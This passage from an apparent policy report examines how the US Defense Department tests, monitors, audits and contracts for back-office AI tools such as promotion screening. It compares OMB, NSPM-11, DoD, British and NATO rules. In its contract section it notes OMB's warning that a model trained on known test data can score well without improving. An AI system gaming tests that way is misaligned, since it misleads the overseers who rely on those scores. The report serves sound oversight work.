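A promotion tool could still avoid the high-impact label in two ways. "Federal employment" plainly covers civilian staff, but a lawyer might argue that it does not cover soldiers. An official might argue that the tool's score is not a principal basis for the decision because people can correct the list. That argument is weak for the files the tool removes, since the board never reads them. An official who rejects the presumption that a tool is high-impact has to explain why in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary.

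For each high-impact tool, OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the following practices or safely stop using the AI:

- Staff test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects real use. If the vendor will not reveal the model, they can send it questions and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.
- The agency writes an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose, data and costs, and compares it with the existing process. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool comments on the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.
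- Staff monitor the tool for changes in the system, its data and the way people use it.
- Operators get training specific to the tool, and people oversee its use.
- Anyone harmed by a decision has access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

OMB also recognises in its memorandum that risks can arise even if nobody can readily tell that a decision took place, as when a tool "silently declines to take an action". One example is a tool that leaves a qualified sergeant off a list.

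For monitoring, OMB asks for testing and "periodic human review" where feasible, but it sets no sample size, error limit or interval. An office that checks 100 random records a week could claim to comply, but so could a manager who looks at a dashboard once a year and would not know the error rate.

Pilot programs are exempt if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. The Army described its screening for sergeants' promotion boards as a pilot. If such a pilot affects real promotions, the people it screens out lose as much as they would under a permanent system, so an office should apply the full list of requirements anyway. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool, but must recertify the waiver every year and cannot delegate the decision.

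### The national security rules changed in June 2026

Many guides to military AI still cite the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It sorted AI into prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. The personnel category expressly included service members and covered promotion, demotion, dismissal and job performance assessments. This category applied when AI was a "significant basis" for a decision, a lower threshold than the "principal basis" in OMB's memorandum.

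The framework required agencies to test tools in realistic conditions, monitor them regularly and reduce over-reliance on them. For personnel tools, agencies also had to consult the workforce and tell people when AI had informed an adverse decision about their employment, with some exceptions.

These protections covered fewer people than the category suggests, because the framework governed only AI in national security systems. The legal definition of those systems includes mission-critical ones, but it does not count routine personnel software as mission-critical. A promotion tool on an ordinary network was therefore probably subject to OMB's rules from the start.

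The framework is no longer in force. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum that had ordered it, together with "associated guidance". An office can still use the framework as a checklist, especially for the duty to notify people. OMB's memorandum provides for an appeal but does not require such a notice.

NSPM-11 requires AI in the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it calls for rigorous testing. Its public text sets no risk levels and no schedule for checking tools. The memorandum ordered a governance policy by 3 September (within 90 days) and standard testing methods by 3 October (within 120 days). The policy is supposed to match OMB's rules as far as appropriate, so an office that already follows them should have little to change.

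Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed. That is right about its general direction, but NSPM-11 is stricter than OMB's rules on one point. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially modify an AI system that forces depend on.

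### DoD's own guidance

DoD's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) covers all AI, including back-office tools. It puts into practice the department's five ethical principles for AI, which are that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pathway is mostly a work plan that divides 64 lines of effort among DoD's offices, and it does not specify how many outputs a tool's owner should check. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 (45%) were incomplete, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's October report by the news site Bot Mutiny.

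The Pathway also led to a Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps project teams find and track risks. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), DoD's chief digital and AI office described the toolkit as "a voluntary process". DoD's December 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems covers operational and live-fire tests, which few back-office tools go through.

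In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that requires DoD to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they are in statute. The strategy did not cancel the Pathway, but it directed the chief digital and AI office to bring existing guidance into line with the strategy, EconoTimes reported. GAO noted that the strategy also calls for measures of how new AI affects the mission. These could include error rates, but a count of users or hours saved might also qualify.

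The board probably cannot waive OMB's practices, even though they are not in statute either, because OMB gives that power only to the chief AI officer. An office told that the board has waived testing should ask which rule the board waived.

### Congress, Britain and NATO

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told DoD to set up a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team's common assessment framework is due in June 2027. If DoD keeps to its 30-day target, it will adopt many models before then.

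Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has been the Ministry of Defence's main AI policy since November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, from concept to disposal, and sets the level of approval according to the risk. It also makes named senior officers responsible for ethical AI in each main part of the ministry. The US rules provide for similar posts, but JSP 936 covers both weapons and office software, so the same policy still applies when a tool moves to a classified network.

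NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, are much more general. They call for testing and assurance throughout an AI application's life, and for the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. They have no risk levels, and each member country applies them through its own rules.

| Document | Status | Covers back-office tools? | Risk levels | After fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
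| OMB memorandum (2025) | In force | Yes, outside national security systems | High-impact or ordinary | Monitoring and periodic human review, with no set audit sample |
| National security framework (2024) | Rescinded in June 2026 | Only in national security systems | Prohibited, high-impact, personnel | Regular monitoring and a process for reporting misuse |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | In force | Yes, in the national security agencies | None in the public text | Government approval of material changes |
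| DoD Pathway (2022) | In use, 45% incomplete | Yes | No fixed levels | Tasks for DoD offices |
| DoD test manual (2024) | Guidance for formal test programmes | Rarely | Set by each test programme | Mainly testing |
| DoD AI strategy (2026) | In force | Yes | No fixed levels | Measures of effect on the mission |
| Fiscal 2026 authorization act | Law, framework due in 2027 | Yes, through the models they use | Left to the framework | Left to the framework |
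| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | In force | Yes | Approval rises with risk | Assurance until disposal |
| NATO principles (2021) | Agreed by members | Yes | None | Testing and assurance throughout use |

### Nobody has to report a wrong record

None of the US documents in force clearly requires an office to report that a back-office tool has been producing wrong outputs. The 2024 framework came closest by telling agencies to set up processes for reporting AI misuse, but a clerk who uses an approved tool properly and gets a wrong answer has not misused it. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include unintentional loss of performance, but the term does not appear again in its public text.

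Sharing fault reports matters because many offices may use the same model. Suppose seven offices use a tool that an update has damaged, and each audits 100 records a week on a different day. If the fault spoils 3% of records, each audit has a 95% chance of including a spoiled one, so one of the offices will probably find the fault within about a day. Without a shared report, the other six have to wait for their own audits, some for nearly a week.

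A service can write its own reporting rule. It might require a report within one working day of any error that could injure someone, and within three days of any fault that affected more than 20 records. The report should give the model version, the dates, the number of records the tool handled, and who received them. The rule should promise that nobody will be penalised for an honest report. Otherwise, the offices that audit most carefully will have the worst reputations because they find the most errors.

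### Who is there to enforce the rules

DoD leaves most enforcement to its services and agencies. The central Responsible AI Division was authorised ten posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three of them, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

Three people could not review every tool. If each spent 1,800 working hours a year on nothing else, they would have about five minutes a year for each of the 60,000 agents that Stanley said DoD had deployed. With all ten posts filled, the office would have 18 minutes per agent. A central office of this size can write rules, share lessons and inspect a sample, but the detailed checks have to happen closer to each tool.

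The Responsible AI Working Council was supposed to share lessons, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four DoD components ran into problems that they said collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while it was building its own oversight structure. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that the council still has no charter and "is at risk of lapsing again".

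GAO's survey of ten components' AI cases, from the summer of 2025, also found uneven preparation:

- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.
- Seven had taken similar steps for oversight activities.
- Six had identified operational risks in the case they described, and four had not.
- Four said that no requirements for their case matched the department's Responsible AI tenets.

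GAO's cases show that a component can formally have an oversight body and still have no matching requirements for a particular tool. They do not give rates for back-office tools, because GAO did not choose them at random and they included target recognition. The Marine Corps also said that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified network, where OMB's rules do not apply.

Policy delays have made it harder to know who is in charge. The deputy secretary of defense wanted a directive setting out the powers of the chief digital and AI office by June 2022. Two years later, the DoD Inspector General found the directive still in draft, along with a more detailed instruction, and said the office's responsibilities were unclear to the rest of the department. DoD has since issued the directive. In December 2023, GAO found that DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce,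 which also made it hard to count its qualified testers.

In August 2025 DoD moved its chief digital and AI office down a level, so that it reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the office's predecessor, said the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters said it would bring research and deployment closer together. In practice, oversight depends on whether an official at the lower level can make a military service stop using a tool.

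DoD's best-known test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is unlikely to help much with personnel or paperwork tools, such as software that drafts awards. It oversees tests of weapon systems, and it now has less time for those. The office had 173 programmes on its list in 2025. After the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts that May, the remaining staff took on more programmes, some outside their expertise, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staff told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults.

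### The missing public list

DoD is exempt from the requirement that other federal agencies list their uses of AI every year and publish most of the list. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also excuses DoD from a simpler duty to certify that it uses certain kinds of common commercial AI.

Eleven civilian agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI for 2024, and 61% of those uses supported internal work such as writing and summarising, according to GAO. Outsiders have no similar list for DoD. One would let a researcher, a reporter or another service see which offices use the same tool and ask how they tested it. GAO had to choose the DoD cases for its review of AI purchases from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

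Secrecy makes sense for some AI tools, because a list of supply tools could show an enemy which software to attack. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that drafts job descriptions, especially since DoD advertises its chatbot platform. DoD could publish a list of the tools that affect its own personnel and keep the rest classified.

Even with the exemption, OMB requires DoD's chief AI officer to track high-impact uses centrally, and requires DoD to publish summaries of its waivers or state that it has none. Anyone evaluating a promotion tool can ask for its entry in the officer's records. If there is no entry and no written decision that the tool is not high-impact, DoD has probably not applied OMB's process to it.

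### What a contract has to secure

An office cannot properly test a commercial tool unless the contract allows it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 purchases across four agencies, including four purchases at DoD, and found several examples of rights that agencies had failed to obtain.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool that assesses disaster damage, but could not share its outputs with other federal and state bodies because it had not secured the necessary data rights. It saved time by buying another tool through an existing contract, but then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, bought maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot it had not asked for. GAO warned that when vendors add unrequested AI, the contract may lack terms for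 handling problems such as declining reliability.

The following terms cover the rights that the checks in earlier sections depend on. The periods are suggestions.

| Right | Wording an office could adapt |
|---|---|
| Test access | The office may run its own cases on any version, before and after the award, and publish the results within the government |
| Data | The office controls its records, corrections and outputs, may share them with other government bodies, and must give written permission before the vendor trains on them |
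| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or its search settings, and keeps the old version available for 60 days |
| Logs | The vendor records the time, exact model version, settings and source documents for every output, and hands over the records in a usable format for six years |

The office should keep its test cases from the vendor where possible. OMB warns agencies to make sure that vendors do not train their systems on known test data, since a model trained on the test data can score well without being any better at the work. The office therefore has reason to query the model directly rather than send the vendor a file of test questions.

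The notice clause also needs to define which changes it covers. NSPM-11 forbids "material" modifications without approval but does not define the word. An instruction to keep answers short may seem minor to a vendor, but adding one lowered the performance of Anthropic's programming assistant. A contract could require notice of any change to the model's identifier or instructions, and of any other change that alters the results of more than 1% of the fixed test cases.

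A single office may struggle to get these terms. A company with hundreds of millions of customers has little reason to keep an old model running for an office of four clerks, and on the F-35 programme even DoD failed to get a contractor to accept a clause. But the department has more leverage when its offices buy together. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the principles in NSPM-11 will become contract requirements, which would spare each office a separate negotiation.

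DoD has also used agreements outside the normal federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed four of these with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Such agreements are quicker and more flexible than ordinary contracts, but GAO has found that they can reduce accountability and transparency. The purchasing office therefore has to write in protections that an ordinary contract might have included by default.

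DoD was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, so one office may repeat another's mistake. DoD agreed with GAO's recommendation to start collecting these lessons systematically.

### Can DoD test a model in 30 days?

Delay can waste staff time and leave agencies with outdated technology. If all 1,400 of DoD's annual reports to Congress took 200 hours each to write by hand, but 35 hours each with a chatbot and a full check of every claim, each month without the chatbot would use about 19,000 extra hours of staff time. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. A tested but outdated model may also make more errors than a newer one.

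Central review can also waste effort. If 50 offices use one chatbot to summarise meetings, 50 separate approvals would mostly repeat the same work. OMB tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses and to reuse one another's assessments. Reuse works for questions such as whether the model is secure, but not for accuracy on local records, because a chatbot that reads typed certificates well in one office may fail on scanned ones in another.

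Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but object that DoD has not built the capacity to evaluate the AI it is adopting so quickly. In May 2026, DoD went from one approved frontier AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks, without a matching increase in test staff or equipment. They argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators stop using tools they have learned not to trust. That may happen when errors are visible, but when errors go unnoticed the greater danger is that people keep trusting the tool.

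They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions, but it dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. They also write that NSPM-11 mandates the deployment of new models within a month, but its public text only calls for making them available "without delay". The 30-day target comes from the January strategy. They are mostly right about responsibility. NSPM-11 names officials to write policies and testing methods, but no office to check that a particular tool meets them.

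Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how soon people can learn the right answer. For a tool that reads personnel files, two clerks can check 299 random outputs in 60 hours of combined work, less than a week each, and software can run the fixed test cases overnight, so a month is plenty if those cases already exist. For the hydraulic pumps in the earlier example, 1,000 pumps produce only two or three failures in a month, which is too few to measure the detection rate usefully.

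DoD could keep the 30-day target for making a model available but drop it for decisions whose outcomes take longer to appear. Staff could use the new model for drafting immediately, while promotion screening and maintenance forecasts stayed on the old version until the new one passed its tests. The need for speed is a strong reason to avoid a queue at a central office, but a much weaker reason to skip a week of checks by the people who will use the tool.

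### Dividing the work

OMB says agencies should let trained officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the results. For a promotion tool, that suggests the official who runs the promotion boards rather than the software team. But that official also wants the tool to succeed, so other people have to test and audit it.

| | Before use | In service | After a serious error |
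|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Defines the job and the error limits, and signs for the risk | Keeps the version records and acts on warnings | Stops the tool, corrects the records and reports the incident |
| Tester | Runs the tests and reports every result, including failures | Tests each new version | Adds the fault to the test cases |
| Auditor | Sets the sampling plan | Draws random samples and reports the error rate | Confirms that corrections reached the copies |
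| Inspector general | Stays out of the design | Checks that the other three did their work, and hears complaints | Investigates concealment or repeated failures |

The auditor should send results to the owner's superior as well as to the owner, who might be tempted to explain away a bad week. An office too small to have its own auditor can exchange samples with a similar office, so that each checks the other's records. The vendor can supply data to all of these people but should not do any of their jobs, because that would create a conflict of interest like the one in the F-35 programme, where the contractor reported the hours that determined its own fee.

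An inspector general needs independence from the tool more than expertise in AI, because inspectors who had helped to choose the error limits would later have to judge their own advice. Inspectors can do much of their work by asking for four documents: the signed acceptance of risk, the full test results, the latest audit sample and the log of incidents. If the tool's owner cannot produce one of them within a day or two, that failure itself counts as a finding. The army, navy and air force also have their own auditors general, who could run the same check on a random selection of tools each year.

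Staff turnover can leave an AI tool without an owner, since military personnel often change posts every two or three years. The personnel office should therefore treat the tool like any other item an officer signs for. Before the owner leaves, the successor should read the latest audit and sign for the tool. If nobody will sign, the office should switch it off.
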